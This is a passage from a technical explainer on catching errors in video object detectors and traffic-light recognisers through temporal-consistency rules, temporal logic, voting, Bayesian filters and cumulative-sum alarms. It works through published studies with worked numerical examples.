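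A gain of 15.5 points is large. For comparison, Kang and colleagues mention that doubling the depth of a standard detector adds 1.7 points on MS-COCO, a common collection of still images. SSD had been trained on MS-COCO and never on footage of this street, so almost any sensible training on that footage might have helped. The gain is measured against the original detector rather than one retrained on the same frames without the corrections, so it doesn't show how much the corrections themselves contributed. The corrected frames also still contain the detector's steady errors, which retraining would tend to reinforce.

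In the earlier version of the experiment, Stanford DAWN scored the detector against the output of Mask R-CNN, a more accurate detector, instead of human labels. That score measures agreement with Mask R-CNN, including any mistakes it makes.

The other two retraining results were smaller. Accuracy on the heart recordings rose from 70.7% to 72.1% after training on 1,000 corrected labels. The camera detector for driving improved from 10.6 to 14.1 mAP, but its corrections came from the lidar detector rather than neighbouring frames.

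Alarms can also help choose which frames people should label. Kang and colleagues had 100 street-video frames labeled in each of five rounds and retrained the detector after each round. In the first round, their algorithm drew frames evenly from the alarms of the flicker, appear and multibox rules. After that, it drew a quarter of the frames evenly from all the rules and otherwise favored the rule whose alarms had fallen most since the previous round, on the assumption that such errors respond to training. The detector reached 62 mAP with 40% fewer labels than it needed with frames chosen at random or by low confidence.

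That result comes from only two runs, and it does not show how much the two temporal rules contributed. The detector reached 62 mAP with a few hundred frames labeled by people, but only 49.9 with 1,000 automatically corrected frames.

### The same rule as a formula

Kang and colleagues concede that some rules about time are hard to express in their interface, and they suggest specialized languages for them. Researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Southern California had already begun to build one from temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. Engineers have long used temporal logic to specify how control systems should behave. The usual versions track a fixed set of signals, but the number of objects in a video changes from frame to frame. Their language, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), therefore adds the phrase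 "for every object in this frame" and a way to store a frame's number and refer back to it.

Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give this example, where C is an object's label and P its confidence score:

□( x. ∀id@x, (C(x, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → □( y. (x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) → (C(y, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6) ) )

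In words, the rule is that if an object in any frame is labeled a cyclist with a score above 0.7, the same object must still be labeled a cyclist with a score above 0.6 in that frame and each of the next five. A detector called SqueezeDet broke this rule on driving video from KITTI because its output contained no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. Finding the violation required no human labels.

If we replace "cyclist" with "car" and assume high scores throughout, the formula would fail on the ten-frame example at frame 3, because of the truck label, and again at frame 6, because of the gap. It therefore catches the errors that the label rule and the flicker rule catch separately. It is also stricter than either rule, because it fails even when a car drives out of view.

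Arizona State University's patent on TQTL, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, relaxes the cyclist rule to accept a pedestrian in place of the cyclist if the pedestrian's box is within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was and scores above 0.6. The KITTI clip passes this version. But the relaxed rule no longer tests the label, only whether the detector still reports a person at about the same spot. It would accept errors like one described by USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, where a detector mistook a cyclist seen from behind for a pedestrian. The school warns that a car might then misjudge the cyclist's next move.

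That case comes from *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, in which Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues applied TQTL to the detectors SqueezeDet and YOLO. According to USC Viterbi, the violations most often came from missed or mislabeled objects, and phantom objects were also common.

These tests used recorded video. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor for live use that takes in one frame at a time and stores only as many past and future frames as the formula needs. A formula that refers to future frames, like the cyclist rule, can fail at once but cannot pass until the fifth frame has arrived. The paper's own rule for vanishing objects instead requires that any object scoring above 0.8 in the current frame, and not near the edge of the image, was also in the previous frame with a score above 0.7.

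On the ten-frame example, this rule would fire in frame 7, as the flicker rule does. It would miss the truck in frame 3 because it does not compare labels, but adding the condition C(id₁) = C(id₂) would fix that. The exception for the edges covers cars that drive into view from the side, but a car that emerges from behind a parked truck in the middle of the image would still set off a false alarm. The transition rule would allow that car's first appearance.

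*PerceMon* reports how long the monitor took in a driving simulator, but not how many errors it found. With ten objects in view, the rule for vanishing objects took about half a millisecond per frame, which is negligible when frames are 100 milliseconds apart. That was almost 40 times as long as with five objects, so the time might not be negligible on a crowded street.

### What a formal statement adds

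Writing a rule as a formula means settling details that ordinary language leaves open. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) extend TQTL with spatial reasoning and use it to write a requirement much like the label rule. A newly detected object must receive a label within one second and keep it until the object disappears. They checked the formula on six frames of KITTI video, sampled at 25 frames a second, and it failed because of the object with identifier 2.

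| Frame | Label | Width of box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 211 |
| 1 | cyclist | 206 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 213 |
| 3 | cyclist | 212 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 107 |
| 5 | cyclist | 189 |

The cyclist's label changes to "pedestrian" twice, and the box coordinates suggest two different causes. In frame 2, the box is about as wide as before and its overlap ratio with the previous box is 0.76, so this is very likely the same cyclist with a new label. In frame 4, the box is half as wide. Its overlap ratio is only 0.43 with the cyclist's last box but 0.82 with a separate pedestrian from frame 3 (identifier 3), so the cyclist's identifier has probably passed to another detection. With correct linking, the cyclist would keep its label but be missing for one frame, which the flicker rule covers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the identifiers by hand and note that some objects are not tracked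 correctly.

The formula is only as reliable as those identifiers, however precise its notation. For systems without reliable identifiers, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest comparing each object with any later box that overlaps its own. Their version also requires the two boxes to have the same label, a condition that a rule about changing labels would have to drop.

Writing the rule as a formula still has practical benefits. Fainekos and colleagues point out that carmakers and their suppliers have no formal way to exchange requirements for perception systems. "The label must be stable" is hard to put in a contract, but a supplier can run a formula on its own recordings and get the same result as its customer. If the strict version is too hard to meet, the two can agree on a weaker one, such as the correct label in four frames out of five. The same formula can be used to search a large archive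 for violations. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran one of their formulas on KITTI's own reference labels and found mismatches there too.

TQTL can also return a number instead of a yes or no. In the scheme Arizona State University describes, a positive value means the output satisfies the formula, and zero or less means it does not. If the rule requires a score above 0.6 and the cyclist scores 0.57, the margin is −0.03, a near miss that an engineer may tolerate. The number adds little for labels, because a label such as "cyclist" either matches or doesn't.

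Using a fixed threshold for every frame is still a crude way to use confidence scores. *Confidence Scores for Temporal Properties over Sequences of Predictions* examines how to combine the scores for single frames into one score for a whole statement, such as that a car is detected at all times. Multiplying the scores for ten frames at 0.9 gives about 0.35, but this assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which they usually aren't in video.

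Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that monitoring should be based on labels at all. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, they argue that translating sensor data into logical statements requires additional learned components, which are often resource-intensive and brittle. Their logic instead uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image, and in robot manipulation tasks its results closely matched the true state of the scene. Their objection is strongest for monitors that use labels to determine what is happening in the world. It is weaker for a flicker rule, which uses labels to check whether the detector is reliable, so a brittle label is useful evidence.

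## Choosing the window and the threshold, and measuring what is missed

A check that raises an alarm at the first contrary label reacts quickly, but it also reacts to every passing mistake. Waiting for more frames lets it ignore most of these mistakes but delays its response. The benefit of waiting depends on whether the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame, and in video they often aren't.

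### Votes over several frames

In a k-of-n vote, the system accepts a label only when at least k of the last n frames agree on it. If each frame is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least k of the n frames are wrong is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of n. With an error rate of 5%, a three-of-five vote has three terms:

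10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

The vote is therefore wrong about 0.12% of the time, roughly a fortieth of the rate for a single frame.

The result is very different if the same error persists through all five frames, for example because the detector misreads the shape of a particular van. The frames are then all right or all wrong, so the vote is wrong 5% of the time. Real errors are a mixture of persistent and independent ones. If a tenth of them come from objects that the detector misreads in every frame and the rest are independent, the vote is wrong 0.59% of the time, mostly because of the persistent errors.

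The vote also adds a delay. At 10 frames a second, the third agreeing frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 20 m/s covers 4 metres in that time. The table gives the shortest delay for several votes, assuming that no frame disagrees once the new label has appeared.

| Vote | Wrong if errors are independent | Wrong if errors persist | Delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
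| single frame | 5% | 5% | 0 s | 0 m |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 5% | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5% | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 5% | 0.4 s | 8 m |

A longer window costs the same delay whether or not the errors are independent, but it pays only if they are.

One way to choose the window is to base it on the time the vehicle has to react. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of how computer hardware faults affect detectors, treats a false or missing object as persistent if the error appears in the same place in 10 of 15 frames, allowing for 50 pixels of movement. The 15 frames correspond to a critical reaction time of about 0.5 seconds at 30 frames a second. The tenth frame can arrive 0.3 seconds after the first, leaving 0.2 of the 0.5 seconds.

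### The alarm load

A driving system makes so many comparisons that a tiny false-alarm rate can still be too high. A system that tracks 20 objects at 10 frames a second checks 20 × 10 × 3,600 = 720,000 object-frames an hour. One false alarm in every 10,000 object-frames would mean 72 an hour, more than one a minute. For one false alarm an hour, the rate would have to be 1 in 720,000.

Published rates need converting in the same way. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) reports a false-alarm rate below 5 in 1,000 for its plausibility checks and calls it negligibly low. If that rate applied to each object in each frame, the busy scene above could produce up to 3,600 false alarms an hour.

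The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, also depends on how often the detector errs, so upgrading the detector can make precision much worse even if the check's settings stay the same. Suppose the check catches every real flicker, and flicker affects 1 object-frame in 1,000. The hour then contains 720 correct alarms and 72 false ones, a precision of 91%. If a better detector flickers in only 1 object-frame in 100,000, the check raises about 7 correct alarms and still raises 72 false ones, so precision falls to 9%.

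Correct alarms can also be too numerous. A detector that mislabels 5% of object-frames at random would produce contradictory labels about 36,000 times an hour in this scene. An alarm for each would be justified, but no driver or planning program could use that many. Engineers usually want an alarm only after contradictory labels have built up.

### A Bayesian filter for labels

Instead of counting votes, the system can keep a running probability that an object is a car, and revise it with every frame. For simplicity, suppose the only possible labels are "car" and "truck". Let b be the current probability of "car", a the classifier's accuracy, and h a small chance that the true label switches between two frames. Before each new frame, the filter allows for a switch:

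b′ = (1 − h)b + h(1 − b)

Then it applies Bayes' rule. If the new label is "car",

b = ab′ / (ab′ + (1 − a)(1 − b′))

and if the new label is "truck", a and 1 − a change places. With 95% accuracy, each "car" label multiplies the odds in favour of "car" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each "truck" label divides them by 19.

The filter allows for a switch, even though cars don't turn into trucks, because the track may pass to another object and the estimate must then be able to change. Without h, it would take a hundred "truck" labels to cancel a hundred "car" labels. With h = 0.0001, a long run of "car" labels can push the probability of "truck" no lower than about 0.000006, and the next prediction step raises it again to about 0.0001. Contrary labels then have the following effect.

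| "Truck" labels in a row | Probability of "truck" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 94% |

The belief switches at the fourth label. It would switch at the second if h were 0.01, and at the seventh if h were 0.0001 but the classifier were only 80% accurate. In this example the filter takes one frame longer to switch than a three-of-five vote, but it adjusts automatically if the engineer enters a different accuracy.

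If errors are independent, four wrong labels in a row have a probability of 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. At 720,000 object-frames an hour, that still produces four or five wrong reversals an hour. If errors persist from frame to frame, wrong reversals will be far more common, and the filter's probabilities will be much too high. After a fifth "truck" label, it assigns "truck" a probability of 99.6%, although the five frames may contain no more information than one.

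The filter smooths the labels, so a check has to compare the filter's output with the raw labels. Raising an alarm whenever a raw label contradicts the filter's settled belief would bring back the 36,000 alarms. Waiting until that belief changes gives far fewer alarms, but they come later.

### Cumulative sums and slow drift

A vote uses only the labels in its window, so it can miss errors that are frequent but spread out. If heavy rain makes every fourth label on a track wrong, no five successive frames contain three wrong labels, so a three-of-five vote never reacts. The Bayesian filter doesn't react either, because three correct labels follow each wrong one.

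A cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a score W that rises with suspicious observations and falls with normal ones:

W(t+1) = max(0, W(t) + ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)])

Here x is the new observation, p₀(x) its probability when the system is working normally, and p₁(x) its probability when something is wrong. The alarm sounds when W exceeds a threshold. If we expect 5% contrary labels in normal operation and 20% in a fault, each contrary label adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 and each agreeing label subtracts ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17. With one contrary label in 20 frames, the score keeps returning to zero. With one in four, it gains a net 0.87 every four frames and passes a threshold of 5 at the sixth contrary label, 2 seconds after the first. Four contrary labels in a row would also trigger the alarm.

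The same sum can detect a box that slowly grows or drifts to one side. Here x is the difference in pixels between the box's size or position and its expected value. The expected value must not follow the box, or the difference will stay near zero.

*Minimum Delay Object Detection from Video* (Lao and Sundaramoorthi, 2019) uses a cumulative sum to decide when a new object has come into view. It takes two definitions from statistics. The average detection delay is the expected time from the change to the alarm, calculated for the change time that makes this delay longest. The false-alarm rate is 1 divided by the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 frames, an object followed at 10 frames a second causes a false alarm about every 1,000 seconds, and 20 such objects cause 72 an hour, as before.

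For any permitted false-alarm rate, the cumulative sum has the shortest delay of all possible rules, provided that successive observations are independent and that p₀ and p₁ are known. Lao and Sundaramoorthi tested their version on 21 KITTI videos with 917 objects. At every false-alarm rate, and with every single-frame detector they tried, it found objects sooner than a simple threshold on the detector's scores. (In the test they counted false alarms as a share of all declared detections, which is not the same quantity as in the theory.)

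Two of the detectors, SSD300 and SSD512, performed almost identically on their own, but SSD512 did better with the cumulative sum. Lao and Sundaramoorthi attribute this to its more consistent results from frame to frame, which let the evidence build up faster. Evidence from repeated errors would build up in the same way, and the method doesn't protect against this because its calculation assumes that, once the object's identity is known, any remaining variation between frames is random and independent.

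### How trackers start and drop tracks

The most widely used rule of this kind is the tracker's own. It confirms a track after several detections, to filter out brief false objects, and deletes it after several misses, so that a real object survives brief gaps. In *Weighted Average Precision*, Li and Velipasalar (2020) use the term "reserved age" for the number of frames a track is kept without a match. Their alarm, based on the same idea, treats a disturbance as serious only if it lasts longer than the reserved age, because the tracker would absorb a shorter one.

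In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues work out what such a rule means for safety. In their example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, using the PointPillars lidar detector at 10 frames a second. The tracker drops an object after nine missed frames in a row. If it drops the stopped vehicle, the car stops braking and accelerates. From physics and simulation, they found that an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can make a crash unavoidable. For that to happen, the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 9 + 5 = 14 times during an approach of at most 55 frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same two numbers.

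The probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames comes from the k-of-n formula. On 1,479 KITTI frames in uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead 5.2% of the time. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used 6.7%, which gives a probability of 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000. Using 5.2% would have made the probability almost 20 times smaller, because the formula is very sensitive to the miss rate. For crowded scenes they had only 67 frames. The measured miss rate was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but the allowance for sampling error raised it to 11%, and the probability to about 1 in 500. Crowded scenes dominated the overall estimate largely because there was so little data on them.

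The formula assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this reasonable for typical cars, but they warn that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one car in 1,000 were of that kind, the probability of 14 misses would be at least 1 in 1,000, nearly 90 times the figure for uncrowded scenes.

A tracker's settings suggest that misses come in runs. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 5.2%, nine in a row would happen about once in 57 years of continuous driving, even with 20 objects in view, so there would be no need to wait nine frames to guard against such a run.

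The drawback of waiting is that the tracker keeps reporting an object for 0.9 seconds after its last detection, even if the object is gone. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) proposes tests that separate these effects. One measures how often a track keeps its identity and stays close to the real object throughout a gap in the detections. Another checks only whether the object has the same identity when its detections resume. A third measures how long a tracker takes to start a stable track. Lengthening the reserved age may improve the second result without improving the first, since a track can survive a gap while its predicted box drifts away from the object.

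### How long detector errors last

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how much the assumption of independence can distort a tracker's beliefs. In one KITTI clip, their detector loses a distant car for three frames and then finds it again. Suppose the tracker was 99.9% sure that the car existed before the gap. If each miss is an independent event with a probability of 5%, the three misses reduce this to 11%:

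0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

Motro and Ghosh instead give each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which tends to carry over from one frame to the next. The first miss is still unlikely, but it suggests that the car has become temporarily undetectable, so the next two misses are unsurprising. Under their assumptions, the tracker still calculates an 87.5% probability that the car exists.

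The same mistake can make a false object look real. In another clip, the detector classifies a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together as a vehicle, with a confidence of about 0.15. Motro and Ghosh show in a simplified calculation that treating four such detections as independent evidence gives a 99.8% probability that the vehicle exists. To correct this, they track false objects too, assuming that these stand still and tend to vanish when the viewing angle changes.

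They tested both changes on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles, using a standard tracking score that deducts points for missed objects, false objects and identity switches. Tracking the false objects raised the score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker one. The "detectable" state added only 0.2 and 1.3 points respectively, possibly because the tracker already allowed for objects hidden behind others. The large gain from tracking false objects is good evidence that false detections persist in the same places.

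Few studies have directly measured how long errors last. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) recorded how many frames in a row the YOLOv3 detector missed a vehicle or pedestrian during a ten-minute simulated drive, and reported that the run lengths followed an exponential distribution, with many short runs and few long ones. Independent misses would produce a similar distribution, so the average run length is more informative than the shape. With a miss rate of p, independent misses last 1/(1 − p) frames on average, or 1.05 frames at a 5% miss rate. If the average run in labeled video is clearly longer than this, the k-of-n formula is too optimistic.

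The length of the runs matters for safety too. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. More frequent detection helped prevent collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75% of frames. The duration of the gaps had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short. For the same reason, *nuScenes* (2019) introduced tracking measures for the time before a track starts and the longest gap within it. An object the tracker never finds counts as a gap for its whole duration, whereas a flicker rule ignores it.

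### Measuring recall

Precision is easy to measure because an engineer only has to check the alarms. To measure recall, the engineer also labels by hand a random sample of tracks that raised no alarm and counts the wrong ones. Kang and colleagues did not measure recall for their street-video rules.

Suppose a day of driving produces 10,000 tracks, of which 200 raise an alarm, and a sample shows that 90% of those alarms are right, so the check caught about 180 errors. The engineer labels 500 of the 9,800 silent tracks, those that raised no alarm, at random and finds that the system had mislabeled 10, or 2%, which implies about 196 missed errors. Recall is then 180/(180 + 196), or 48%. Because the sample of silent tracks contained only ten errors, this estimate is imprecise. Counting only the uncertainty from that sample, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 34% to 63%. Labeling more silent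 tracks would narrow it.

Recall also depends on whether we count errors or wrong frames. Suppose a system makes 90 errors that last one frame each and 10 steady errors that last 100 frames each. A check that catches all the brief errors and none of the steady ones has a recall of 90% if we count errors, but only 8% if we count wrong frames. The second figure is closer to what matters for a car that acts on every frame.

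An object that the detector never picked up has no track, so sampling tracks cannot reveal it. To find those objects, people have to label everything in randomly chosen stretches of video. This is expensive, but missed objects are too common to leave out. According to *Failing to Learn* (2017), the detectors of the time missed objects much more often than they reported objects that weren't there. Test drivers also notice false objects more easily, because the car stops or swerves for them.

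### Looking for objects missed throughout

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues later developed a method that can find some of these omissions, described in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022). They were mainly concerned with training data, where people labeling lidar recordings sometimes miss a vehicle entirely. Their system, Fixy, learns from existing labels what is normal for each kind of object, such as the volume of a truck's bounding box or the speed of a pedestrian, and then scores new tracks by how plausible they are.

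To find missing labels, Fixy runs a detector over the same recording and links its boxes into tracks. It discards every track that contains a human label and ranks the rest by the average logarithm of their plausibility scores. In one example, a truck has two boxes with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 m³, which score 0.37 and 0.39, and a speed of 2 m/s, which scores 0.21. The track's score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

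A track ranks high when the detector reported it steadily, with a believable size and speed, where people had marked nothing. The most likely explanation is that the people missed a real object, so consistency over time is evidence of a human error here and a reason to flag the track.

Kang and colleagues audited one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 objects that the labelers had missed throughout. Fixy had ranked 18 of them among its top ten candidates for each class, a recall of 75%. With only 24 objects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 88%. They also found missing labels in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset released by Lyft. In those scenes, 69% of Fixy's top ten candidates were real omissions, compared with at most 39% for the consistency rule from the earlier work. The organization's own first audit had also missed one of the objects Fixy found, a motorcycle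 close to the car and visible for less than a second.

Fixy found the human errors by comparing the labels with a detector's output, so the 75% is not the recall of a check on a detector. Fixy cannot find an object that both the labelers and the detector missed.

Fixy can also look for detector errors without human labels by ranking the least plausible tracks first. On five Lyft scenes, Kang and colleagues removed all errors that the flicker, appear and multibox rules had already caught. Of Fixy's top ten remaining candidates, 82% were real errors, some with a confidence as high as 95%. Many of these tracks had no gaps and lasted more than two frames, so the simple rules could not have caught them, but their boxes changed or overlapped in unlikely ways. If a false object keeps a normal size and speed, Fixy will rate it as plausible.

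Detecting an error that is steady in every respect requires comparing the outputs with something outside their sequence. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* tested this by adding a constant error to the distance of every object and comparing the result with a grid built from sensor data. With grid cells of 0.2 metres, the comparison detected more than 90% of errors of 0.4 metres. With cells of 0.5 metres, the smallest error it could detect was 0.7 metres.

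### Temporal fusion

Many newer detectors use temporal fusion, combining earlier frames with the current one. This helps with blur and brief occlusion, but it also makes successive outputs agree for a reason unrelated to whether they are right. If a detector uses five frames at a time, two successive outputs are based on four of the same frames.

Suppose a single-frame detector labels a cyclist "car" in three frames, then "cyclist" in two, and repeats this pattern. It is wrong 60% of the time, and the label changes often enough to trigger any flicker rule. Now suppose the detector instead takes a majority vote over the last five frames. Every set of five contains three "car" frames, so the output is always "car", no alarm sounds, and the error rate rises from 60% to 100%. If the pattern had been two "car" frames and three "cyclist" frames, the same vote would have removed all the errors.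 The output is steady in both cases, so a consistency check cannot distinguish them. Real fusion networks combine frames in more complicated ways, but they raise the same problem.

*High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes a closely related effect. Its method fills gaps between detections using an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. It carries earlier detections forward to recover objects that the main detector has missed. If an earlier detection was false, the method can carry that forward too, turning an occasional false object into a continuous one.

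With ordinary smoothing, a check can still read the detector's raw output before smoothing. A fusion detector may have no such output, because it combines the frames inside the network. To recover the lost evidence, an engineer can run a second detector on single frames and compare its labels over time. This takes extra computation. The second detector will also make some errors that the main one doesn't, and it will share some of the main detector's persistent errors.

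## Allowing for scenes that really change

A traffic light that turns from red to green is still the same object, but a rule against all label changes would raise a false alarm each time the detector correctly reported the change. Engineers therefore add exceptions for real changes, though each exception also lets some errors through.

| Real change | Example | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object changes state | traffic light, indicator, car door | separate rules for kind and state | a wrong state can pass as a real change |
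| Objects separate or combine | a cyclist dismounts | allow the change if the expected second object appears | false alarm if the detector misses the second object |
| An object goes out of sight | a car passes behind a truck or leaves the image | suspend the rule while the object is hidden | no check during that time |
| The camera moves | the vehicle turns | predict where each object should now appear | errors in the map or the vehicle's position |
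| The picture cuts to another scene | television news | restart the comparison at each cut | no comparison across cuts |
| A lit lamp looks dark | a pulsed LED | longer exposure, or tolerance for dark readings | blur, or slower detection of real failures |

### Separate rules for kind and state

A rule about an object's kind, such as traffic light or car, needs no time window. An object's state may change, but only as fast as it can in reality. A car's indicator goes on and off once or twice a second, but a traffic light's red phase can't be that short, so each type of state needs its own window.

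Some detectors combine an object's kind and state in one label. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) describes the traffic-light system of the University of Toronto's self-driving car. Its labels include "3-red" and "3-green" for a light with three lamps. A change between those two is normal, but a change from "3-red" to a label for a four-lamp light has to be an error, because a light doesn't gain a lamp. The system doesn't link a detection to a mapped light of a different type, so such an error shows up as a gap in the track.

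When a cyclist dismounts, the correct label changes, because "cyclist" means a person and a bicycle together. A rule can accept "cyclist" followed by "pedestrian" if a bicycle appears beside the pedestrian. This rule is stricter than the relaxed TQTL formula described earlier, which accepts the pedestrian alone, but it will raise a false alarm if the person's legs hide the bicycle from the detector. An opening car door widens the box without changing the label, so a rule about box size needs a larger margin for stationary cars.

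### A table of allowed transitions

A traffic light can change at any moment, but in many countries it changes only from green to yellow, yellow to red, and red to green. Wu and colleagues build this order into a hidden Markov model. The model works like the Bayesian filter for labels, but it has a separate probability for each pair of states instead of a single switching probability.

An engineer can fill in the table from the average length of each phase. If a phase lasts D seconds on average and the camera records f frames a second, the chance that the phase ends between two consecutive frames is 1/(D × f). The probabilities below assume 40 seconds each of red and green, 4 seconds of yellow and 10 frames a second.

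| From | To red | To green | To yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| yellow | 0.025 | 0 | 0.975 |

Let p(i) be the current probability of state i and a(i, j) the table's entry for a change from i to j. For each new frame, the program first predicts

p′(j) = Σᵢ p(i) a(i, j)

It then multiplies each result by e(j), the probability of the detector's new reading if the light is in state j, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

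p(j) = e(j) p′(j) / Σₖ e(k) p′(k)

Suppose the detector reads the right colour 90% of the time and each wrong colour 5% of the time. The program has assigned red a probability of 1, and then the readings change.

| Identical readings in a row | Probability of green after "green" readings | Probability of yellow after "yellow" readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 46% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.2% |
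| 4 | over 99% | 4% |
| 5 | over 99% | 41% |
| 6 | over 99% | 92% |

The program accepts the allowed change, from red to green, at the third reading and the forbidden one, from red to yellow, at the sixth. It accepts yellow despite the zero in the table because it eventually infers that the detector missed a green phase. This helps if a bus hid the light while it was green, but it also means that misreading red as yellow for half a second is enough to change the result. A false green is more dangerous than a false yellow, yet it needs only half as many readings because green does follow red.

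Wu and colleagues set their probabilities partly from the detector's measured errors and partly by experiment, and used a separate model for each type of light. On about 10,000 test images, tracking and filtering together raised accuracy from 92.8% to 96.0%. Some of the lights in those images were completely hidden, which favours any method that uses earlier frames, because no single-frame detector can read a hidden light. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the transition table.

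The table also has to match local practice. ASAM's *Enumeration TrafficSignalSemantics*, part of an industry standard for describing driving scenarios, lists a state, such as Germany's combined red and yellow, in which traffic should get ready but must not yet cross the stopping position. According to *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, signals may flash while a train goes through a crossing, and some flash at night on a schedule. A table without these states would make a check flag lights that are working normally.

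### Apollo's rules on a short sequence

Apollo is Baidu's open-source software for self-driving cars. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, the documentation for version 2.0, describes a component called the Reviser, which corrects the colour that a neural network has read. It has three rules:

- The Reviser outputs a red or green reading at once and saves it.
- If the reading is black or unknown, the Reviser outputs the saved colour, provided that the light's status has been certain "for a period of time". Otherwise it outputs black or unknown.
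- It changes any yellow after red to red, until green appears.

The documentation doesn't specify the period in the second rule or set a minimum duration for any colour. "Black" can mean that the lamp is off or that the network's colour reading is uncertain, so the Reviser can't distinguish a failed lamp from an uncertain reading. If the network finds no light in the area it searches, Apollo outputs "unknown" and skips the Reviser.

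The next table applies these rules to an invented sequence at 10 frames a second, assuming the saved colour is still usable when the black reading arrives. The readings stay the same between the listed times. The last two columns show alarms from two checks on the uncorrected readings. One checks that the colours follow the usual order, and the other checks that each colour lasts at least a second. Both ignore black readings.

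| Time (s) | Real colour | Reading | Apollo's output | Order alarm | Duration alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | green | green | green | | |
| 0.1 | green | black | green | | |
| 0.2 | green | green | green | | |
| 10.0 | yellow | yellow | yellow | | |
| 14.0 | red | red | red | | |
| 20.0 | red | yellow | red | yes | |
| 20.1 | red | red | red | | yes |
| 30.0 | red | green | green | | |
| 30.1 | red | yellow | yellow | | yes |
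| 30.2 | red | red | red | | yes |

Apollo's rules correct the dark reading and the first false yellow, but they accept the false green at 30.0 seconds. That green also cancels the protection against yellow, so the next false reading gets through too. The order check misses both errors because green, yellow and red appear in the correct order. The duration check catches them, but only after the green has ended, and by then the car may have started to move.

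In Germany, the order alarm would sound in almost every cycle if the network read red and yellow together as "yellow". Apollo's correction would be harmless there, because the car has to wait either way.

To reject a single false green, the system has to wait for more readings. In *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*, Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025) store the last nine detections of each light. They weight each detection by its confidence, reduce that weight steadily to zero over three seconds, and choose the colour with the largest total. On average, recognising a real change took three to five detections and added 103 milliseconds. Two cameras fill the same store, which helps keep this delay short. The total delay, including image processing, averaged 184 milliseconds and reached 381 in the worst case.

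Autoware's behavior velocity traffic light module, part of another open-source driving system, delays only the signal to stop. Until a stop signal has lasted for a set time, the software treats it as permission to pass. This prevents a car from braking for every false red, but it also makes the car respond late to each real one. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres during each tenth of a second of delay. By contrast, Polley and colleagues treat an unknown colour as red.

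### When a lit lamp looks dark

Many LED lamps switch on and off too fast for people to notice. Suppose a lamp pulses 100 times a second and is lit for half of each 10-millisecond cycle. A camera with a 1-millisecond exposure records no light from the lamp if the exposure starts during the first 4 of the 5 dark milliseconds. Those 4 milliseconds are 40% of the cycle, so 40% of frames show a dark lamp.

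The frame rate determines how these frames are spaced. At 30 frames a second, the lamp goes through three and a third cycles between frames, and no more than two frames in a row are dark. At 20 frames a second, it goes through exactly five cycles, so every frame shows it at the same point in its cycle. If the lamp pulses 100.1 times a second instead of 100, that point drifts slowly, and the lamp looks dark for 4 seconds and then lit for 6.

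An exposure of at least 5 milliseconds would always catch some light from this lamp, but it would also blur moving objects and could overexpose the image on a bright day. With a shorter exposure, the software has to decide what a dark reading means.

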